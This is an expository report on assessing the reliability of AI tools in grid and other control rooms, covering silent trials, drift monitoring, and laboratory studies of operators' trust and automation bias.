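Poor logs also limit what a track record can show. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs and actions afterwards, or the reasons for those actions. A log that marks each failure may still be too coarse if it does not distinguish missed events from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad compared assessments with and without that distinction after a single failure. In one comparison, the assessment that made the distinction required about 10 trillion further faultless decisions to restore 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the one that did not. With weaker prior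 evidence, no number of faultless decisions would have been enough. Few control rooms will need figures of that size, but the type of error takes almost no effort to record at the time and may be impossible to recover later.

A record also goes out of date. The rule of three applies only to a fixed tool in fixed conditions, and Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates or changes in the operating environment. On power grids, those periods are rarely long. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, says that engineers must keep tuning their models because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast. If engineers retrain a tool every year, each version will face at most about 52 weekly emergencies, so even a perfect record can't bring the upper limit below about 6 percent.

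Failures speed up the turnover of system versions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the data on that failure obsolete. The current version of a system therefore tends to have a clean record, no matter how badly earlier versions performed.

Individual operators see even fewer cases. Someone who works one shift in five will meet a weekly emergency about ten times a year. If the tool is right all ten times, the upper limit on its error rate is still 26 percent, using the exact calculation because ten cases are too few for the rule of three. If the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, this operator will wait nearly ten years, on average, to see it fail in an emergency.

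### Testing before release

Some hospitals test new models in stages. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes the sequence at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, where developers test a model on data from past patients, then on a more recent group where possible, and then on live data without affecting care. A control room can follow a similar order and add simulated emergencies.

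Engineers can replay a past event by feeding the tool the measurements that operators had at each moment and comparing its output with what happened next. They should leave out any event that the developers used in training. Replays test alerts better than recommended actions, because a recording can't show how the grid would have responded to a different action. To test a recommended action, engineers need a simulator that calculates its effects.

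British researchers have built such a simulator for air traffic over London. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how it combines historical and live data with a model that allows for uncertainty about how aircraft will move. The simulator is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS and its partners are developing AI agents that control simulated aircraft. The partners aim for full automation, but a NATS engineer told journalists Karp and Iannotta that the agents could support human controllers in the medium term. Controllers who watched early versions of the simulation sometimes objected that an aircraft would never have entered there, or that a sector was the wrong shape.

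A simulator can also supply emergencies that are missing from the tool's operating record. Engineers might generate 3,000 storms over a weekend, and if the tool handles them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its failure rate. But that limit applies only to storms from this simulator. If the engineers made them by varying six real storms, the tool may have faced only six kinds of problem, and if the simulator doesn't include iced-over sensors, the test doesn't show how the tool handles them. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A disastrous recommendation in a realistic storm is worth knowing about, however rare such storms are.

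In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the tool runs on live data but operators don't see its output. Engineers store each output with a timestamp and score it once the outcome is known. This can uncover problems that did not show up in past data. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks affected infants above unaffected ones, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

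That collapse was unusually bad. *DEPLOYR* reports on 12 models that predicted laboratory results, most of which scored only several percentage points lower in silent running than on past data. One possible reason for the drop is that some information in the hospital's archive was not available to the models in live use. The researchers recommend basing the final decision to release a model on its silent results.

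Live running also tests whether a tool is fast enough. Project Bluebird's agents failed an initial test, and the team blamed processing power rather than the agents' logic, according to CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body. A correct instruction that arrives too late is still a failure, and a replay that waits for the tool to finish would not reveal the delay.

A silent trial collects cases only as fast as the events occur, so evidence about rare events builds up slowly. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that six months of silent running at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London produced 1,052 cases for a model that predicted how long children would stay. Every admission supplied a case, and each prediction could be checked against the actual length of stay. Weekly grid emergencies would supply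 only 26 cases in the same time. If the tool made no mistakes in those cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate would still be about 11 percent.

Even in a silent trial, some outcomes are missing. Operators still prevent overloads on their own initiative, so engineers can't always tell whether the tool's hidden warning was right. If the tool and the operator choose different remedies, engineers can't tell from the disagreement alone which was better. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. A grid company might score the tool on whether it predicts that a line will pass 90 percent of its limit, which happens far more often than an overload. That gives more data, but a tool could predict heavy loading well and still predict overloads poorly.

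### Keeping the record current

After release, engineers should score the tool separately for each type of situation and each type of error. Otherwise, good results in calm weather can hide poor performance in storms. Separate scoring also leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes the error rates less certain. If 3,000 cases without an error are divided equally among ten situations, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate rises from 0.1 percent for the whole set to 1 percent for each situation.

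Engineers need to watch for drift, a gradual change in conditions or performance. They can track errors directly, but this can be slow. Suppose a tool's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent and engineers can score 100 cases a month. They should expect four errors a month instead of two, but even at the old rate, about one month in seven would have four or more. It may therefore take most of a year to be sure that the rate has risen.

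Checking a tool's inputs is quicker than checking its predictions because it doesn't require outcomes. If a nuclear plant fits a new type of vibration sensor, engineers can see within hours that the readings no longer resemble the training data. But some of these changes are harmless, and input checks miss other changes, such as when the same vibration starts to mean something different after a pump overhaul. There is little evidence on how well organisations do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

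When developers update a tool, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same archived cases and examine those that only the old version got right. They can then run a silent trial of the new version while the old one stays in service. The archive becomes less useful with repeated use, because developers learn what is in it and start to fit their models to it.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how assessors can count some of the old version's record towards the new version if they have grounds for believing that the new one is at least as reliable. The amount of new testing needed depends on how confident they are in that belief. According to the paper, assessors should not simply extend a past trend of improvement, since the next update may break it.

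Pooling records from several control rooms helps with the shortage of cases. Twenty similar control rooms that each meet a critical situation once a week would collect 3,000 cases in about three years. They would all have to use the same version of the tool throughout, and a single storm that hits five of them does not count as five independent tests. A pooled average can also hide how differently the tool performs in a control room whose grid is unusual.

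Operators could then see a record that none of them could build alone. For a storm warning, the screen might show that the current version has handled 60 storm cases, of which engineers have scored 47 and found one wrong. One error in 47 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10 percent, and the rate among the 13 unscored cases might be higher or lower than among the scored ones. Experiments on how people respond to a tool's errors can help show whether operators would adjust their trust to match such figures.

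## Laboratory experiments on how trust responds to errors

Few operators see enough emergencies to learn from experience how often a tool is wrong in them. In a laboratory, researchers can set the error rate, present dozens of cases in an hour and ask people how much they trust the tool after each one. Most of the tools in these experiments were simulated controllers or scripts that gave preset wrong answers, not models that had learned from data. This difference matters little for how people react to a single error, because they see only a wrong answer. It matters more for what they learn about the pattern of errors, since a script can scatter its errors at random, while a learned model tends to fail on particular kinds of case.

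### Faults in a simulated dairy

Much of the field goes back to an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, which used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with conventional automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Faults in a pump began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

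Trust was slow to recover from faults. In the 1992 thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee reports that faults continued to affect trust for several trials. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reports that trust began to recover even while a fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. People may have learned to work around a fault that stayed the same, which is harder with a machine-learning tool whose errors change between versions.

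Two further experiments in the 1992 thesis examined when people left the plant on automatic. Their trust in the controllers, combined with their confidence in their own manual skill, best predicted this choice. A time-series model that included both, along with each person's general leaning toward automatic or manual control, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Such models also use data from earlier trials, so part of the close fit may come from people keeping the setting they already had.

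Muir and Moray used a similar plant in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) and gave its pump various control and display errors. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to independent components. People used the automation they trusted and watched it less. If operators treat a grid tool the same way, a run of bad wind forecasts could reduce their trust in its overload warnings, even if a separate model produces the warnings.

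The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. When Jieun Lee repeated the Muir and Moray experiment with 12 male students, and later with engineering students, faults had only a fairly small effect on trust. The original had even fewer participants, so chance could explain some of the difference.

### Which errors cost the most trust

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of single errors more closely. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them in 40 trials which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from a simulated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

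| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered participants' trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. Trust fell less when participants kept their own correct answer than when they gave it up to follow the aid, although the aid had made the same mistake. This is a poor way to learn about a tool, because a grid operator who catches a bad recommendation in the simulator has just as much evidence against the tool as one who carries it out and overloads a line.

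Still, the small changes added up, and trust ended higher for the more reliable aids. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the 70 percent aid, 74 for the 80 percent aid and 82 for the 90 percent aid. People can rank tools by reliability if they learn the correct answer after every case, but control rooms often cannot provide that feedback.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found that people's trust in an automated car fell steeply when they first saw that it was imperfect. Their trust then recovered gradually over the following intersections if the car drove well.

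People may forgive errors if they know why a tool makes them. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from a simulated detector. They expected it to perform well, but after seeing it err, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might make mistakes. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted, so students seem to have used it to excuse errors rather than to spot them.

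Errors on easy cases are especially damaging to trust. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an aid that made errors either on easy trials or only on hard ones. People who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less on the hard trials too, disagreed with it more and performed worse. It is reasonable to judge a colleague this way, because someone who misses obvious problems will probably miss subtle ones too. The inference is less safe for a machine-learning model, which may misread a picture that a child could read and still be excellent at finding faint patterns in vibration data.

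### The beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these findings into a simple model, named after the beta distribution in statistics. It keeps two running totals for each person, one for good experience with the tool (a) and one for bad (b). Expected trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

trust = a / (a + b).

Each success adds w_s to a, and each failure adds w_f to b. The starting values of a and b stand for what the person expected beforehand.

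Suppose an operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so trust is 0.80, and the weights are w_s = 1 and w_f = 3. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. One failure raises b to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. Restoring it takes 12 successes, because (8 + 12)/(13 + 12) = 0.80. A second failure would then lower trust only to 20/28, or about 0.71, because the totals are larger, but recovery would again take 12 successes.

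After many cases the starting values stop mattering. If the tool is right in a share r of cases, trust settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f).

With the illustrative weights, a tool that is right 90 percent of the time has a trust level of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. To keep trust at 0.80, the tool would have to be right about 92 percent of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who monitored four simulated drones through 100 trials, with a threat detector that was right 70 to 90 percent of the time. The model's typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. However, its predictions relied partly on participants' own trust ratings, which they gave after every trial. Guo and Yang updated the model with each person's ratings from the first 10 trials and from every tenth trial after that.

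Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the model to 130 people with a poorer detector, right 62 to 70 percent of the time. They sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicts, "disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and "oscillators" swung up and down. The average fitted values were:

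| Type | People | Starting a | Starting b | w_s | w_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 231.93 | 128.35 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 71.78 | 335.22 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 3.83 | 3.47 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 176.57 | 154.68 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, even though the largest group gave slightly more weight to a success than to a failure. When trust is above one half, a failure changes it more than a success of equal weight because there is more trust to lose. With the average values for this group, the first failure lowers trust by 0.0033 and the first success raises it by 0.0022.

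Both steps are much smaller than the fall of 0.18 in the worked example. The starting totals add up to about 360, so these participants' initial expectations counted for more than all 100 trials. With the average values, trust rises only from 0.64 to 0.66 over a whole session at 66 percent reliability. Averages can hide large differences between people, and the model fitted the oscillators badly, so their weights mean little. Even so, the data suggest that most participants did not overreact to single errors.

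In Guo and Yang's model, each new case changes people's trust less as they gain experience. This is sensible if the tool stays the same, but risky under distribution shift. With the illustrative weights, an operator who has seen 1,000 cases at 90 percent reliability has trust of 0.75. If the tool's reliability then drops to 60 percent, the next 100 cases contain 40 errors, yet trust falls only to 0.70. A newcomer who started at 0.80 and saw only those 100 cases would end at 0.36. Real operators may react faster once they suspect that something has changed. Guo and Yang explicitly assume that the tool's ability is constant and that outcomes are clearly right or wrong and known at once.

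Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*, found that the order of errors affects where trust ends up, contrary to what the model implies. They had people review an image classifier whose overall accuracy was constant, with its errors either at the beginning or at the end. Participants who knew the subject formed a bad first impression if they saw errors early, and they trusted the classifier less for the rest of the session. Those who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as errors appeared. Novices over-relied on the classifier because they could not recognise its errors. If operators behave like the knowledgeable participants, they may continue to distrust a tool that performs badly in its first weeks, even if it later improves.

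A questionnaire at the end of a session can miss losses of trust that occurred earlier in it. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai and colleagues (2013) tracked trust while people drove a robot and detected losses from early failures that ratings after the run did not show.

### False alarms and misses

The beta model treats all failures alike, although false alarms and missed events give operators different reasons for caution. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms should make operators less likely to act on an alarm, while misses should make them less likely to assume that all is well when no alarm sounds.

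In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed failures in conventional automation. They ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an alerting aid. When an unreliable aid raised false alarms, participants handled system failures worse. When it missed failures, they did worse on their other tasks instead, as one would expect if they were watching the gauges themselves.

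Dixon, Wickens and McCarley complicated this finding in a follow-up with 32 students, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Misses affected only reliance on silence, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, and did more harm to overall performance. False alarms may be worse partly because they are hard to overlook. Everyone in the room hears one and someone has to deal with it, whereas a miss may go unnoticed unless damage follows. Operators can therefore know much more about a tool's false alarms than about its misses, even where a miss does far more harm.

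Lower compliance after false alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) presented students with alarms while the students worked on another task. A known share of the alarms were true, and about 90 percent of the students responded to roughly that share. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none. With the pump-seal alerts, this kind of matching did almost as much harm as ignoring every alert.

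People's responses to an alarm can depend on what they hear about it as well as on their experience with it. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) found that false alarms slowed responses, but that a rumour that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was counteracted the delay. Students alone with a screen also lack other evidence that a controller would have, so false alerts may have a different effect in real air traffic control.

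### The 70 percent threshold

An unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid at all. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated the reliability below which this happens. They used 35 data points from 20 studies, mostly of automation that did not use machine learning, to fit a line relating an aid's reliability to the change in performance compared with working unaided. The line crossed zero at about 70 percent reliability. Reliability affected performance more when workload was high, apparently because busy people depended on the aid even though it was imperfect.

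Researchers have since used 70 percent widely as a rule of thumb, including in the design of both experiments by Yang and co-workers described above. But Chung and Yang's detector shows why one figure cannot settle whether an aid is useful. In every condition it caught 80 percent of threats and raised false alarms on 40 percent of harmless scenes. Its reliability went from 62 to 70 percent only because the share of scenes with a threat went from 10 to 50 percent:

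| Threats per 100 scenes | Detector's reliability | Correct alerts | False alerts | Score from never reporting a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 8 | 36 | 90% |
| 50 | 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The detector had not become any better at telling threats from harmless scenes. In the first condition, always following it would give worse results than never reporting anything, but in the second it would give better results.

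The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, the worse aid had a d′ of 1.05, which corresponds to about 70 percent accuracy if both kinds of case are equally common and both kinds of error equally likely. The students' accuracy without the aid was about 82 percent on the same basis, and they got worse when they used it. A beginner who was 60 percent accurate alone could have gained from it.

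Checking a detector's advice can take attention away from other work. In Chung and Yang's experiment, participants also had to keep a drifting circle on target, and could not do so while looking at the drone pictures. Disbelievers checked the pictures in 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for Bayesian decision makers. Their threat detection was not significantly better, and they lost points on the circle, so their total score averaged 963, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers. The groups were based on how participants reacted, not on random assignment, so distrust may not have caused the whole gap. The experiment also did not test anyone without the detector. But even when the detector's reliability was at or below 70 percent, the people who relied on it more did not score lower.

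A better threshold for a control room would be specific to its operators, mix of cases and costs. A fair test would compare performance with and without the tool on the same cases, and count neglected work in the result.

### Changes that people do not notice

People's trust in a tool may not rise when the tool improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had 98 people decide whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was 51 to 49 and the pattern appeared for 1.2 seconds, so good advice from the simulated aid was valuable. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, trust did rise when the aid's reliability increased from 70 to 100 percent.

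Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right. The aid made no errors in the last 50 trials, but someone who disagreed with it could easily have counted its advice as another mistake. Operators are in a similar position when they do not try a suggested remedy, because they cannot see whether it would have worked. If a control room releases a weak tool and relies on retraining to improve it, trust may therefore not recover on its own, and the control room may need to show operators scored results from the new version.

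When a tool gets worse, reliance may fall less than trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors. Participants reported modestly lower trust afterwards, but their reliance on the advice fell even less. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, and the review mainly found that researchers of AI advice seldom measure what people do after an error.

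Software might help to detect such a mismatch. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether they accept its answers, and compares it with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. The 15 sessions included six cases in which the system detected too much trust and the chatbot's answer was then corrected. The gap between the two estimates narrowed in all six. But a human observer supplied the evidence about trustworthiness, so this version could not detect a decline that the observer had missed.

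### From half an hour to years of shifts

Chung and Yang's participants saw between 30 and 38 errors in about half an hour. An operator who handles ten emergencies a year, with a tool that is wrong in one of them, would need at least 30 years to see as many. The experiments cannot show whether a loss of trust lasts until the next emergency, or how trust changes in the meantime as operators talk to colleagues and receive new versions of the tool. Frequent errors also keep people wary, so these sessions are poor evidence of how operators react when a tool fails for the first time after a long run of good advice.

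Students differ from operators in ways that could skew the results in either direction. They have little skill at the task, so they may miss errors that an operator would catch. They also risk losing no more than a small bonus, whereas an operator who follows a bad recommendation may black out a town. An operator might therefore stop using a tool after one serious error, or might keep using it because the procedures require it.

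Some experiments have made failures rarer. In one by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), which Yang and colleagues describe, people had 20 good experiences with a simulated process-control aid and only one or two failures. Trust still fell sharply after a failure. In a 2019 driving study by Kraus and colleagues, which Jieun Lee describes, a rare fault lowered trust only briefly, and trust then continued to rise. An operator who faces ten emergencies a year would need two years to have even 20 good experiences.

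## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

Experiments on automation bias test whether people catch a tool's failure in time, which a trust rating taken afterward does not show. Researchers give participants a tool that is usually right, arrange for it to be wrong while other evidence on the screen is correct, and record what the participants do.

People using an advisory tool can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice even though the available evidence contradicts it, as when a reactor operator shuts down a pump that the tool has identified as faulty while the gauges point to a valve. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Complacency means checking the tool too little. It does not lead to an error as long as the tool is right, and even an operator who checks everything can be misled.

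Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on mostly conventional automation and explained both complacency and automation bias by attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. If the automation is consistently right, people can shift attention away from it without consequence, which encourages them to shift more. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Later AutoCAMS experiments suggest that the claim about training is too strong.

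### Better overall, worse when the aid is wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a simulated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges were always right.

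| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. They also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. The aid would therefore do net harm only if the mistakes it caused were at least 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. That might well be the case in a control room, because a tool trained on routine data is most likely to fail in an emergency.

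One possible explanation is that people see the contradicting evidence but believe the machine. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally trusted the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. This suggests that students in the flying tasks often failed to look at the gauges, although a written choice with no other work to do is much easier than flying.

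### AutoCAMS and the aid that is right until it is wrong

Researchers in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, to study whether people checked an automated aid's diagnosis. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An alarm then comes on, and the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair. The aid, which is simulated and does not use machine learning, names a cause.

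Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The software logs every click. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needs to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. A simple fault requires two readings and a harder one three or four. The hardest require two readings and two interventions in the system, because similar faults look the same until someone intervenes. The checking score is the percentage of the required steps that a participant completes between the alarm and the first repair order.

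Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the system. Fourteen then worked without an aid. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis, and while the aid was right, they completed on average 93.5 percent of the steps needed to check them. Yet 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

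How much the aid did made little difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. The share was 43 percent with an aid that only diagnosed, 50 percent with one that also recommended actions, and 36 percent with one that carried out the actions once the student agreed. With 14 students in each group, those differences could easily be chance.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who followed the aid kept to their normal pace and may not have taken in what they read.

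In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four could not correctly recall the values. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the readings contradicted it. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, just four had gaps in their recall.

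These numbers are small, but they are evidence that click logs can overstate how carefully operators check. Most of the students who erred in the first experiment had opened the raw measurements, so a control room that logged only that action would have counted them as careful.

### Professionals and AI advisers

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots, who may be harder to mislead than students because they have more experience. The pilots flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, much like the students' imaginary nitrogen readings.

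In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. Two conventional aids helped them when correct, but when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit. Errors did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. This conflicts with the AutoCAMS result, perhaps partly because the pilots were under time pressure.

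Radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gives them wrong recommendations, so experience does not fully protect against automation bias in medicine either.

Newer experiments on AI advice provide less evidence about professionals because most tested novices. People still accept a lot of wrong advice, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but novices may have been unable to tell it was wrong, so a high acceptance rate alone does not prove automation bias. AutoCAMS provides stronger evidence of automation bias because the researchers had taught the students how to diagnose each fault, and the readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

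### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to let people experience the tool's failures in training. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure also raised the share of necessary steps that students completed from 92.0 to 97.4 percent. These students' trust gradually recovered as the aid diagnosed later faults correctly, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before.

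That experiment lasted at most a couple of hours after the first failure, so it can't show whether the habit survives months of good advice. The benefit also seems limited to the kind of failure that people have seen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used AutoCAMS to compare students who had only heard that the aid could fail with students whose aid had missed two of ten faults in training. Afterwards the aid raised no alarm for two faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for another:

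| Share of students who erred | Warned only | Had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had seen missed faults watched the system more closely when no alarm was on, and far fewer of them missed the first silent fault, though the warned students caught up after one miss of their own. Seeing missed faults did not make students better at rejecting the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses in training made students check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent.

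Operators therefore need to practise with both false diagnoses and missed events. For a learned tool, trainers could take examples of both from the current version's mistakes on archived cases. They would need a new set after each update, because practising on mistakes the tool no longer makes could leave operators watching for the wrong ones.

Teaching people about automation bias can help a little. In Skitka's second experiment on the flying tasks, which had 144 participants, students who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least reminds people to check, while silence does not.

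The same experiment tested two milder forms of forced checking. Some students were told in training that they must verify every instruction, and half of all the students saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. The software still let students respond without checking, so withholding the confirm button until they opened the readings might reduce errors more. But this would not have stopped the 11 AutoCAMS students who opened everything and still followed the aid. Requiring operators to type in a key reading would make it harder to open it without taking it in, although these experiments did not test that.

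Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Across the experiment, crews missed about 31 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss only about 10 percent of events. But the partners shared a screen and an aid, and the "co-pilot" also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. A colleague who works from the raw data without seeing the tool's output would be a fairer test of a second opinion.

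The evidence that making people answerable for their decisions reduces automation bias is fairly weak. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their experiment, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

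Spillner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from an earlier team on whether judging a case before seeing the advice helps people resist wrong advice. In a control room, judging first would also lose much of the time that a diagnostic tool saves. It does not protect against errors of omission, because when the tool misses an event there is no advice to prompt a judgement.

### When skipping a check makes sense

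Some of what researchers call bias may be a sensible use of time. Let q be the probability that a piece of advice is wrong, s the share of wrong advice that a check catches, L the cost of following wrong advice, and c the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

q × s × L > c.

Suppose a grid tool makes one wrong recommendation in 200, and following it creates five hours of extra work. Checking a recommendation takes two minutes and catches nine mistakes in ten. Over 1,000 recommendations, an operator who never checks follows all five wrong ones and loses 1,500 minutes. An operator who always checks spends 2,000 minutes checking and loses, on average, another 150 to mistakes the checks miss. Never checking therefore takes less time overall, but an experimenter who looked only at the five wrong recommendations would give the first operator an error rate of 100 percent.

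If a wrong recommendation could black out a town, L would be so large that checking would nearly always be worthwhile. Occasional checks may be worthwhile even when L is small, because they can show that a tool has become less reliable. The same reasoning applies when the tool gives no alert. An operator who checks each gauge as often as the risk warrants will still sometimes miss an event that occurs between checks.

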